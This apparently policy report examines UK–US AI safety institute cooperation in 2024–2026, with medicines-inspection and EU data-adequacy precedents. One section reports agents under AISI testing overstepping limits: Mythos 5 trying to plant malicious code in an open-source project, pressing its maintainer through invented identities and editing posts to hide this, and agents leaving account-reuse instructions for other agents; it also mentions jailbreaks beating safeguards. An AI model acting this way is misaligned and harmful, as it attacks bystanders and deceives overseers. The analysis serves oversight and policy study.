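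Neither the upgraded Claude nor OpenAI's o1 performed far better than models already on the market. On the American hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 of 40, one fewer than the best comparison model, while o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice research questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences once the testers gave it suitable software. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, defeated Claude's safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers routinely got past them.

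The institutes published two apprentice-level scores for o1. Their summary gives 36%, behind the best comparison model, while the fuller technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, level with that model. The four comparison models were the upgraded Claude and the three that the institutes had compared with it in November. None scored above 36% at this level in the published November results, yet one reached 46% in December. The models had probably not changed, so the likelier cause is a difference in tools or scoring. In the American test, the scoring method changed o1's result from 35%, when the testers averaged over single attempts, to 45%, when one success in ten attempts counted. A reader in a third country who took one of these figures as a fixed property of the model would have been misled.

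The institutes wrote that they had "a limited period" of access before release but did not specify the number of days in their summaries. They acknowledged that more time and resources could have broadened the findings. They also spent far less per task than a human expert would have cost, which may have made the models look weaker than they were.

In their strongest caveat, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers of the technical report on Claude not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. The tests covered a narrow set of abilities, and judging the size of a risk also takes other information. For o1, they tested an early version that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. They declined to draw any conclusion about other versions, including the public one.

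AISI withheld its biology findings from the reports on both exercises, so the published biology results are American only. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its own safety report on o1 but noted that it had left out the results. But for o1, the American side brought in experts from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies, whom AISI could not have called on alone. Access to a partner's specialists may be as valuable as the partner's test scores.

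### Joint testing since then

AISI's publication list includes no further joint British–American report on a single model until the assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The institutes kept working in parallel on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in test exercises that included other countries. AISI also tested American models on its own, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

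The two institutes could test Kimi K3 without an American company's consent or White House approval because it was a Chinese model that anyone could use. The test fit the memorandum's description of a joint exercise "on a publicly accessible model." The institutes had gone beyond the memorandum in late 2024 by testing unreleased models together, and their next published joint test was of Kimi K3.

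### Export controls in June 2026

The clause that makes information sharing subject to national law soon began to look important in practice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, whose secretary had signed the memorandum two years earlier, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were restored on 1 July, according to an October analysis by the legal site Lawfare. Stan, citing Bloomberg, describes the restriction as barring Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

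A rule worded that way applies to a British government tester like any other foreigner, and the published summary of the memorandum contains no exemption. The United States would not have broken its commitment by applying the rule to AISI, because it had promised to share only what its laws allowed.

The administration then moved from using law to using approval lists. It exercised the control over early access that Constantin reported in July through a scheme called Gold Eagle, which covered Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. The White House called the scheme voluntary. Britain's access now depended on an American office that could use anything from a formal export rule to a telephone call.

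### What went wrong in AISI's own laboratory

The cautious side gained an argument of its own in July, when agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times on seven models. It disclosed on 4 August that the agents had overstepped in ten of those runs between 25 and 28 July, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

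In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the change, and when somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. In another case, an agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

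The testers were responsible for several of the causes. A faulty prompt led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Data transfers through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, alerted AISI's security team, which then stopped every run within about an hour. The testers had deliberately left the internet open, so the agents did not break out of AISI's sandbox by using it.

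AISI promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and on 1 October it published an update on the changes and the work that remained. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

This incident could make a home government reluctant to send its companies' most capable models, with filters removed, to a foreign laboratory that had failed for three days to notice one of them attacking strangers. However, AISI reported the incident itself within a week of finding it, and poor containment was not only a British problem, since OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment in the same month. US officials did not cite the incident when they restricted AISI's access in September. Still, a memorandum that covers access ought to specify how the tester will contain the model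 and how quickly it must report an accident, and neither the British–American summary nor the Canadian announcement does.

### The seventeen-day hold

The White House's request that American labs hold back new models from AISI became public on 24 September 2026, but AISI had lost some access earlier. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that by 9 September Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to a set of US organisations and promised to work with the government to widen access as quickly as possible.

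On 22 September Donald Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations. The same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counts the Opus 5.5 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. On 25 September a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request. According to Stan, it came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

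Officials gave two justifications. One was that US systems had to be protected before partners saw the models, which stops applying once the security review is finished. The other was that the companies are American, which applies to every future model. The official who gave the second justification told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request, and Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to its model. It is less clear whether OpenAI complied, and the company would not comment. On 28 September, during the hold, AISI published a test of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which had attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's work on American models had not stopped, but the institute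 may have obtained Astra before the request, so the publication does not prove that OpenAI ignored the White House.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and adds Google DeepMind to the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again. The Straits Times reports more narrowly that developers may share models with Britain without running afoul of the administration. By that account, companies could give AISI their models but did not have to, as before.

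The two reports are 17 days apart, but AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 on 9 September, so the interruption lasted at least 32 days.

### Did the memorandum fail?

One view is that a deal without legal force gave way as soon as a powerful party found it inconvenient, and events support much of this. Britain had no procedure to invoke and no right to a notice period. In terms of the inspection formula, detection was certain because the newspapers reported everything, but a breach carried almost no penalty. Even "breach" overstates what the memorandum required, since its published summary never promised access to unreleased models. It was the voluntary arrangement between AISI and the companies that failed, and the two governments had never agreed in writing that Washington would not interfere with it.

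The looseness of the deal may also have let access return quickly, though the evidence does not establish this. The administration had only to withdraw its request, with no treaty to reinterpret or court case to settle. A formal suspension of a binding agreement might have taken longer to undo and might have hardened both sides. But Butcher's account credits a minister's lobbying and does not mention the memorandum. The same looseness would also make it easy to cut off access again.

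The 17-day hold was long for an institute whose main value lies in the weeks before release. AISI has regained access, but it can no longer run the pre-release tests it missed. Such tests can change what a company releases, as AISI's findings on GPT-5 did. AISI can still examine Opus 5.5, but any weakness it finds will be in a product people already use.

On balance, the memorandum had little to do with either the hold or its end. Access depended on the administration's tolerance and the companies' goodwill, and both returned. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, and want it to develop work that does not depend on such access. A binding agreement would have helped only if it bound the White House as well as the Commerce Department, and American negotiators would surely have insisted on a national security exception.

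A more realistic fix is a clause that lets the United States examine a model first but requires that the partner receive it after a fixed number of days, and in any case before release. Suppose a developer gives governments access to a model three weeks before release. If US agencies take the first ten days, AISI still has eleven. This would satisfy the security argument, though not the argument from ownership. If the United States refused to discuss such a deadline, that would show which argument mattered more to it.

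Britain and the United States still disagree about how to govern AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Neither position prevents the two countries' institutes from testing a model together, but a partner that objects to regulation may come to suspect that test results will be used to justify it.

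### Signs that a deal is failing

A lack of joint reports is a poor guide to whether two institutes are still cooperating. Britain and the United States published no joint report on a model in the nineteen months between the o1 report and the Kimi K3 assessment, though both institutes were working with the same companies on safeguards during that time. A simple register of the partner country's frontier models is a better guide. It would record whether the institute tested each model before release, for how many days, and with which safeguards off. Such a register would have shown Anthropic's first omission on 9 September 2026, two weeks before the White House request became public. Because a single missed model can have an innocent explanation, the institute should question the other government after two in a row from the same developer.

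The register should also show what the institutes still do together. If they jointly test only models that anyone can test without permission, they have stopped sharing what was hard to share. The same is true if each institute publishes some of its results from a joint exercise and withholds the rest from its partner as well as from the public. AISI's unpublished biology results are not evidence of this, because withholding a dangerous finding from the public is ordinary caution. Outsiders cannot tell whether unpublished results were shared with the partner, so the institutes have to record what they pass on.

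Another warning sign is that the people who signed the agreement no longer make the decisions. The memorandum assigns the work to the two institutes, but by 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director was deciding who saw new models. Even a friendly and competent institute can therefore be unable to deliver. One side can check for this by asking the other's staff for something small that needs their government's consent, and noting who answers and how long it takes.

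A minister had to lobby to end the September hold, and a minister can do that only once or twice a year. If institute staff cannot settle the next interruption themselves, continued access will depend on a politician having time to intervene.

The British–American text of 2024 and the British–Canadian one of 2026 both say the partners will "explore" staff exchanges. If two partners renew their own agreement and still only promise to explore exchanges, they have not carried them out, and they should either commit to a date and a number of people or drop the clause.

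## Accepting another country's tests: the case of medicines inspection

Under their memorandum, the British and American institutes share findings, but each still runs its own tests. Accepting a partner's tests in place of one's own goes further, and medicines regulators have spent half a century working out how to do it.

Americans and Europeans use many medicines made in factories abroad. Regulators inspect these factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on ingredients, equipment, records and laboratory checks that keep every batch to the same standard. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for the United States. In the EU, each member state has its own inspectorate, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates them. Before the two sides relied on each other's inspections, they sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year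 even if it had a strong record, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023).

### From a treaty to an informal scheme

In October 1970 the ten countries of the European Free Trade Association founded the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention (PIC), a treaty under which each would accept the others' factory inspections. Membership stopped growing at 18. Several members belonged to what became the EU, whose law let only the European Commission make such agreements with outside countries. The Commission was not a party to the convention, so those members could not agree to admit anyone new. Australia was the last country to join, in January 1993.

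The inspectorates got round this in November 1995 by founding the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, which runs alongside the convention under the joint name PIC/S. Its members are authorities rather than states, and no country had to ratify anything, so the obstacle in EU law disappeared. Unlike the convention, the scheme does not oblige members to accept each other's inspections. Members follow a common GMP guide, train inspectors together, exchange information and assess each applicant before admitting it. The FDA, which had stayed out of the convention, joined the scheme in 2011. PIC/S had 53 member authorities by 2019, according to Abram and Abdoo's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts the number at 56 or more, about three times the convention's peak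 membership.

Regulators also get less from the looser arrangement. The FDA may read reports from PIC/S members with which it has no recognition agreement, but it has to weigh each one case by case alongside other evidence, which its officials told GAO takes a lot of work. One regulator sent a three-page report with few details. Results are similar in a separate programme for inspecting the makers of active ingredients. According to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*, regulators in that programme readily share their inspection plans but have made only moderate progress in sharing reports, and joint inspections have fallen by half.

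Common technical rules for testing medicines also spread without a treaty. In 1990 regulators and drug-industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH, renamed the International Council for Harmonisation in 2015) to agree on the evidence a company must submit for a new medicine. An expert group drafts a guideline, the regulators consult on it at home, the ICH adopts a final text, and each regulator writes it into its own rules or guidance. The guidelines spread because a company that follows them can use the same studies in all three markets. This is the coordination game again, because once regulators in the largest markets want one format, a smaller regulator that insists on another bears most of the inconvenience itself. Including industry helped adoption, but it also let firms help write the rules they would have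 to follow. That objection would be stronger in AI, which has only a handful of developers.

### Why the first transatlantic agreement stalled

The United States and the European Community signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, and it took effect on 1 December that year. Its annexes covered six sectors, including telecommunications equipment, medical devices and good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections for medicines. The medicines annex gave the FDA three years to judge whether the inspectorates of the 15 member states were equivalent to its own. The two sides never fully implemented that annex.

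GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) identified the weakness within the first year. Nearly three months into the transition, the FDA had no comprehensive plan for the assessments. By August it had a plan and a budget, but no method for applying the annex's roughly 30 criteria. FDA officials had not yet determined which features of the American system a partner must share to count as equivalent. They intended to decide this as they proceeded and to withhold final judgment on every country until the three-year transition ended. They expected the transition to take 105 staff-years and cost about $8 million, or some $530,000 per country.

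The two sides had not even agreed on a definition of good manufacturing practice, which their inspectors were checking for. The FDA defined it as the legal requirements for making, packing and storing a drug, while the Europeans defined it as the part of a company's quality assurance that keeps products consistent. Arnold & Porter's *Impact of the EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement on Pharmaceutical Product Inspections* (2017) points out that the annex contained both definitions. In June 1999 the two sides agreed that each would keep its own. FDA officials told GAO that identical wording was unnecessary because what mattered was whether the systems were equivalent. That is reasonable, but it made the method that the FDA lacked even more important.

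Trade secrets were another obstacle, because the FDA blacked them out of the reports it sent to Europe. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) names confidentiality and American doubts about some European inspectorates as the main issues, and says the doubts became critical after ten countries, most formerly communist, joined the EU in 2004. Enlargement may explain why nobody revived the annex in the 2000s, but it cannot explain why the annex first failed, because the three-year period ended in 2001. The gaps that GAO found fit the dates better, but its auditors wrote before the deadline and could not show that these gaps caused the failure.

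The project also had little support outside industry. TACD (2001), a forum of American and European consumer groups, called mutual recognition a trade promotion device that industry had pushed heavily because it could cut costs.

### What changed in 2012

The US Congress removed two obstacles with the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012. The act allowed the FDA to recognize a foreign authority's inspections if the FDA found the authority "capable" of inspections that met American requirements. It also allowed the FDA to share certain trade secrets with a foreign government without the company's written consent. The FDA first had to certify that the government had the legal authority and a demonstrated ability to protect the secrets, and then obtain its written commitment to do so.

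In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to watch its internal audits, in which European officials check one another's inspectorates. The FDA had observed 12 by the end of 2016, and only after that did the two sides sign a new annex. The annex's text, *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017), and the FDA's description set out a six-step procedure.

1. Compare the laws. The EU checked whether American rules on manufacturing gave the same assurance as its own. The FDA reviewed each member state's legislation, since EU law leaves some discretion to national governments.
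2. Audit the inspectorate. European auditors score it on 78 indicators drawn from the PIC/S assessment programme, and the FDA gets three months' notice so that it can attend.
3. Observe an inspection. During the audit, the visitors follow the authority's inspectors through a factory.
4. Declare the partner capable. The authority submits a package with the audit report, four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors who wrote them, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire, its procedures and a list of its factories. The FDA then has 70 days from receiving the English translation to decide.
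5. Exchange reports. An authority must send a report on a marketed product within 30 days of a request.
6. Keep the right to inspect. Either side may still inspect a factory in the other's territory, but it must give written notice, let the local authority come along and treat such visits as exceptions.

The new annex replaces some 30 criteria with seven. An authority needs legal power to inspect, sound handling of conflicts of interest, the ability to judge risks, oversight of the factories it regulates, sufficient resources, trained inspectors and the means to protect the public from bad medicines. The Americans call an authority that meets these criteria "capable" and the Europeans call it "equivalent". Its procedures may still differ from the partner's.

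Under the annex, accepting a report means relying only on its factual findings. The FDA and a European authority can agree on what an inspector saw in a factory but respond differently under their own laws. The recipient can refuse a report, giving reasons, if the report is inconsistent or the product turns out to have defects. Either side can suspend an authority's recognition, and each recognized European inspectorate is audited again every five to six years.

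### Twenty-eight assessments against a deadline

The US trade representative signed the annex on 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump first took office, and the EU's trade commissioner signed on 1 March. This time the negotiators had set a series of deadlines for the work, with a penalty for missing the last. If the FDA had not assessed eight member states by 1 November 2017, the exchange of reports would start late. If it had not assessed all 28 by 15 July 2019, despite having complete packages, the annex would end.

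The FDA met every deadline. It recognized the first eight inspectorates on 1 November 2017, and according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) it recognized the last, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, four days before the annex would have lapsed. The EU, which had only the FDA to assess, finished in June 2017. European states had their own reason to want every inspectorate recognized. Importers could stop retesting American medicines on arrival only once the FDA had recognized them all, so one slow authority delayed the benefit for the rest.

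The arrangement was first used 19 years after the first signature and eight months after the second. The eight-month figure alone is misleading, because three years of observed audits came first and PIC/S had already given the auditors a common standard. The arrangement has since held up well, including through the pandemic. When Britain left the EU, Britain and the United States replaced the lost coverage with a separate agreement that took effect on 1 January 2021. Switzerland signed its own agreement with the FDA in January 2023.

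### What it covers and what it saves

The agreement excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as veterinary vaccines and similar products. A decision on including human vaccines and plasma-derived medicines was due by July 2022, but in June 2026 they were still not covered, and neither were advanced therapies or products in clinical trials. The agreement has covered animal medicines since 30 May 2023, when the FDA recognized 16 member states for them. The FDA recognized the rest on 29 May 2026.

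Pre-approval inspections are harder to accept from another country than routine ones, because inspectors have to tailor them to one company's application and a fixed timetable. The FDA has said it will share and use them only after each side has studied the other's programme. Each side may also choose to rely on the other's inspections in third countries such as India and China. The FDA began doing so in March 2020, and the EU began doing so case by case in October 2025.

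Accepting each other's inspections has spared the regulators a moderate number of their own. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that by December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European authorities had also done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 at theirs. The FDA used European reports in place of about 100 of its own inspections in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 in 2023. For 2025, the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 368 recognized inspections under the EU. Some of the increase may come from animal medicines, which the 2025 figure includes.

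It is harder to tell how much these reports freed American inspectors for other work. FDA drug inspections in Germany fell by 71%, from 69 in 2019 to 20 in 2023, while its inspections worldwide fell by 36%. The agreement may explain some of that difference, but the FDA was short of investigators throughout, and its inspections in Canada, with which it has no such agreement, fell by 53%. The FDA also still has to do some inspections itself, because the European inspectors looked at something else or because the product, such as sunscreen or anti-cavity toothpaste, is a drug only under American law.

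Nobody has shown whether agreements to accept another country's inspections make medicines safer. The FDA asked a National Academies committee to study such agreements around the world, and the committee found surprisingly little data on how well they worked. The FDA's published figures are counts of inspections, not of defective medicines.

### What an AI institute would need from a partner

Before an AI institute can accept a partner's evaluation, it has to know which model the partner tested. A model is harder to identify than a factory because its developer can change it overnight, as AISI found with the two versions of Mythos Preview. The developer can identify the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any of them change. The same weights behave differently with different safeguards, instructions or tools, so the report has to record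 these too. The certificate that accompanies each batch of an imported drug is a precedent for this kind of record.

The partner must also have tried about as hard to draw out the model's abilities. Comparison is much easier if the partner reports how the score rises with the budget, not just the final score.

Even careful testers will sometimes get different results. Suppose a model's true success rate on a simulated attack is 30%, and two institutes each allow ten attempts with the same set-up. The chance that their counts differ by three or more is about 22%. A recognition agreement that treated every such gap as a sign of poor work would regularly produce false accusations. With 100 attempts each, a gap of 30 percentage points would almost never arise by chance, but the testing would cost ten times as much. The FDA has a similar problem when two inspectors visit the same factory and find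 different faults. It treats each inspection as a snapshot, and the regulators then discuss why their results differ.

The logs of an AI test serve the same purpose as the full report of a factory inspection. A score of zero can mean that the model lacks an ability, that it refused, or that a tool broke, and only the logs can show which. A partner that receives only the score would be in the same position as the FDA with the three-page report.

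Regulators spent more time checking competence than anything else, and an institute could check it in much the same way. It could review a few past evaluations in full, look at how the partner trains its testers, and send staff to watch a test. Unlike a medicines inspector, it could also train a model to show a dangerous skill only when the prompt contains a password, hand the model over without the password, and see whether the partner's testers can still get the model to show the skill. If they miss it, they may also miss a skill that a developer overlooked.

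Finally, the partner has to protect what it receives. Logs from a biology or hacking test can contain the dangerous instructions that the test was designed to draw out of the model. The American law of 2012 is a useful precedent because it requires a partner to have the legal authority to protect information, show that it can do so, and promise in writing that it will. For AI, the partner should also have to show that it can contain the model during testing, given what happened in AISI's laboratory.

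An agreement that copied the medicines annex would exclude the British and American institutes because they lack legal powers, even though a partner would want to rely on their testing experience. Since acceptance covers only facts, an AI agreement can drop the requirement for enforcement powers and leave decisions to whoever receives the report. The requirement for legal access is harder to drop, because an institute that a developer can turn away may have nothing to report, and a developer that dislikes an institute's findings can stop inviting it.

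### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The most useful idea to borrow is that regulators recognize the inspectorate and then accept its reports as they come. An assessment of an institute does not lapse when a new model appears. If each of the Network's ten founding members assessed the other nine, two at a time, at the FDA's pace of 70 days each, the desk work alone would take nearly a year. At the cost the FDA expected in 1999, nine assessments would come to about $4.8 million, roughly half the American centre's annual budget. The institutes could reduce this work by auditing each other jointly against one list, as the Europeans do, perhaps starting from the Network's best-practice document.

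The comparison fails most plainly on timing. Good manufacturing practice changes slowly, so a report on a clean factory remains informative for years. A model evaluation can go out of date in weeks, when the developer updates the model or someone finds a better way to prompt it. An accepted AI report therefore needs an expiry date and should lapse at once if the model changes. Auditing an institute every five or six years would also be far too infrequent, because its methods change with every generation of models. Even a 30-day deadline for sending reports is too long if developers give testers only three weeks before release, since the report could arrive too late to affect the release.

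The number of companies matters as much, because accepting another country's tests helps most when there are too many companies to inspect. In January 2024 the FDA had 4,743 drug factories subject to inspection, and it had carried out 1,065 inspections in the previous fiscal year. Each European report it can use lets it send someone to a factory that would otherwise go uninspected. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a strong institute can test most of their important models itself, so a second institute's test serves as a check on the first. If each of two institutes has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their errors are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If one simply accepts the other's result, the chance of missing it is 10%. The real benefit of a second test is smaller, because institutes that share software and methods will also share blind spots,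 which is a reason to keep some methods different.

Reports on AI models would also flow mostly in one direction. Europe and the United States both make and import medicines on a large scale, so each had something to gain from the other's inspectors. If an AI agreement followed the same rule, with each side accepting the other's tests of products made in the other's territory, most countries would be accepting American tests of American models. They would be relying most on the institute whose government has the strongest interest in those companies' success. The medicines annex addresses bias through a questionnaire and regular audits. However, the FDA is a large regulator with its own legal powers, while the American AI centre now answers informally to the White House.

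For these reasons, recognition suits small institutes better than large ones. An institute in Kenya or Singapore that cannot test every major model loses little by accepting a British result, since the alternative is often no test. It could do this without a reciprocal promise, much as the EU does when it issues an adequacy decision on another country's protection of personal data. Britain and the United States should probably keep testing the same models separately and reserve formal acceptance for costly work whose results are unlikely to be disputed. It makes sense to begin with open-weight models, because a government that doubts a partner's report can download the same weights and run the test again.

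## Judging another country's rules adequate: the case of personal data

Since 1995, EU law has, with some exceptions, prohibited companies from sending personal data (any information about an identifiable person) to countries that protect it poorly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift the prohibition for a country by adopting an adequacy decision.

The European Commission has adopted three adequacy decisions for the United States, and the EU's highest court struck down the first two. This is good evidence that one-sided recognition tends not to last when the two sides disagree about something important, in this case surveillance.

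### From assessment to decision

Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets the legal test (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The European Commission must examine the other country's laws and how officials apply them, including when police and intelligence agencies may read personal data and whether the people affected can go to court. It must also check that the country has an effective independent regulator and consider any treaties the country has joined.

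In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union defined "adequate" protection as "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, so a country may use different methods as long as they work in practice. The FDA similarly accepts inspectorates whose procedures differ from its own.

The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* describes the procedure. The Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (the EU's national privacy regulators acting together) gives an opinion, member state representatives approve the text, and the Commission adopts it. Companies can then send data to the country as if it were inside the EU. A decision can also cover one territory, one sector or an international organisation. The American decisions have covered only companies that signed up to a set of privacy rules.

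The Commission also has to check the country's rules on transferring the data onward to other countries. Without such rules, a company could send European data to Japan and from there to a country the Commission had never assessed. A country that relaxes these rules therefore risks losing its adequacy status.

After adopting an adequacy decision, the Commission must monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, and it can do so immediately in urgent cases. Reviews have been slow. The Commission found South Korea's protection adequate in December 2021 and published its first review in July 2026, four years and seven months later.

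### Safe Harbour, 2000 to 2015

The Commission adopted its first adequacy decision for the United States, known as Safe Harbour, on 26 July 2000. An American company joined by promising the US Commerce Department that it would follow certain privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could pursue a company that broke its promise. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had joined, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schrems* (2015).

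In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data on a large scale. The Commission investigated and found that every company involved in one of the programmes, PRISM, appeared to belong to Safe Harbour. In November 2013 it concluded that the scheme as it then worked "cannot be maintained". But it thought revoking the decision would hurt the member companies, so it left the decision in force and opened talks with the US government.

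Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, had already complained to the Irish data protection regulator, which oversees Facebook's European subsidiary. The regulator rejected the complaint because the Commission had found American protection adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice, the only court that can declare an EU decision invalid.

On 6 October 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Commission's Safe Harbour decision without deciding whether the scheme's privacy principles were good enough. According to the Court's *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision* (2015), the Commission should have assessed whether the United States ensured equivalent protection, but it had assessed only the scheme. The scheme bound companies but not public authorities, and companies had to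 disregard it whenever it conflicted with American national security requirements. The Commission had identified no American rules limiting interference by public authorities and no effective legal protection against it. The Court also held that the Commission could not stop national regulators from investigating complaints like Schrems's.

### Privacy Shield, 2016 to 2020

On 12 July 2016 the Commission adopted Privacy Shield, which let Europeans complain about surveillance to an American official, the Ombudsperson. By then Facebook was relying on standard contractual clauses for its transfers. These are Commission-approved terms in which the recipient of the data promises to protect it. Schrems revised his complaint to challenge those transfers, and the Irish High Court sent a second set of questions to the Court of Justice.

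On 16 July 2020 the Court upheld the clauses and struck down Privacy Shield. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and for some programmes it set no limits. Europeans could not enforce their rights against the American authorities in court. The Ombudsperson did not make up for this, because the office had no guaranteed independence and no power to give binding orders to the intelligence services.

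The Court also made the clauses harder to use. Before sending data, a company must check whether the recipient can keep its promises under local law, and regulators must stop the transfer if the recipient cannot.

### The Data Privacy Framework since 2023

The American response was more substantial this time. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order limiting surveillance, which led to the Data Protection Review Court, a body in the Justice Department that can issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The Commission adopted its third decision, the Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023.

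Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the Commission's decision that American protection of personal data was adequate. Latombe argued that the US Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found that the rules on appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges gave enough protection, as Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025) explains. It also held that judicial review after the event was enough for bulk collection, according to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*, and that the Commission could amend or repeal the decision if American law weakened.

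The General Court judged American law as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that this departs from earlier rulings. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that later events must also be taken into account. The difference matters because Donald Trump has since returned to office, and a president can change an executive order without Congress.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds, which concern the independence of the Review Court's judges, whether the law properly established the court, the lack of prior approval for bulk collection, and the president's power to secretly change the purposes of that collection.

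A new problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The European Commission's adequacy decision mentions the FTC 259 times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) by noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded. noyb wants the Commission to withdraw the decision, and the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission in July to review it.

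Officials on both sides see little danger. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the American official in charge of the framework expects no practical effect, because the FTC can still act against companies that break their promises. A Commission official added that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. That is true, but Article 45 requires an independent regulator for the commercial side as well, and the 2015 judgment held that the reliability of a scheme based on companies' promises depends on its supervision.

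On 19 November 2026 the framework was still in force, with more than 3,700 participants. Latombe was waiting for the Court of Justice to rule, and Schrems had announced a new challenge but not filed it.

### How long each decision lasted

The periods below run from each decision's adoption to the ruling that ended it, and the last one runs to 5 December 2026.

| Period | Arrangement | Days | Approximate length |
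|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2000 – 6 October 2015 | Safe Harbour | 5,550 | 15 years 2 months |
| 6 October 2015 – 12 July 2016 | No decision | 280 | 9 months |
| 12 July 2016 – 16 July 2020 | Privacy Shield | 1,465 | 4 years |
| 16 July 2020 – 10 July 2023 | No decision | 1,089 | 3 years |
| 10 July 2023 – 5 December 2026 | Data Privacy Framework | 1,244 | 3 years 5 months |

The two gaps total 1,369 days, or about three years and nine months, so no adequacy decision has been in force for about a third of the time since the first ruling in 2015. The current framework will outlast Privacy Shield if it remains in force until mid-July 2027.

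The national security exception that contributed to the Court striking down Safe Harbour had been in the text since 2000. The Court could not rule on it until somebody brought a case, and Schrems complained only after Snowden's disclosures. Safe Harbour's fifteen years in force therefore do not show that it was well designed.

During the gaps, companies turned to other legal tools. After the 2015 ruling, Luxembourg's justice ministry listed some that were still available, including standard clauses, consent and binding corporate rules, which govern transfers within a corporate group, according to Lexgo's *The Commission's US Safe Harbour decision invalidated by the CJEU*. Facebook kept sending data under the standard clauses. This became riskier in the second gap. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for transfers it had made under the clauses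 since the 2020 ruling, and ordered it to suspend them. Seven weeks later the new framework gave Meta a legal basis to continue. For a large company, the gaps meant legal costs and the risk of a fine more than an end to transfers.

### Decisions that have held

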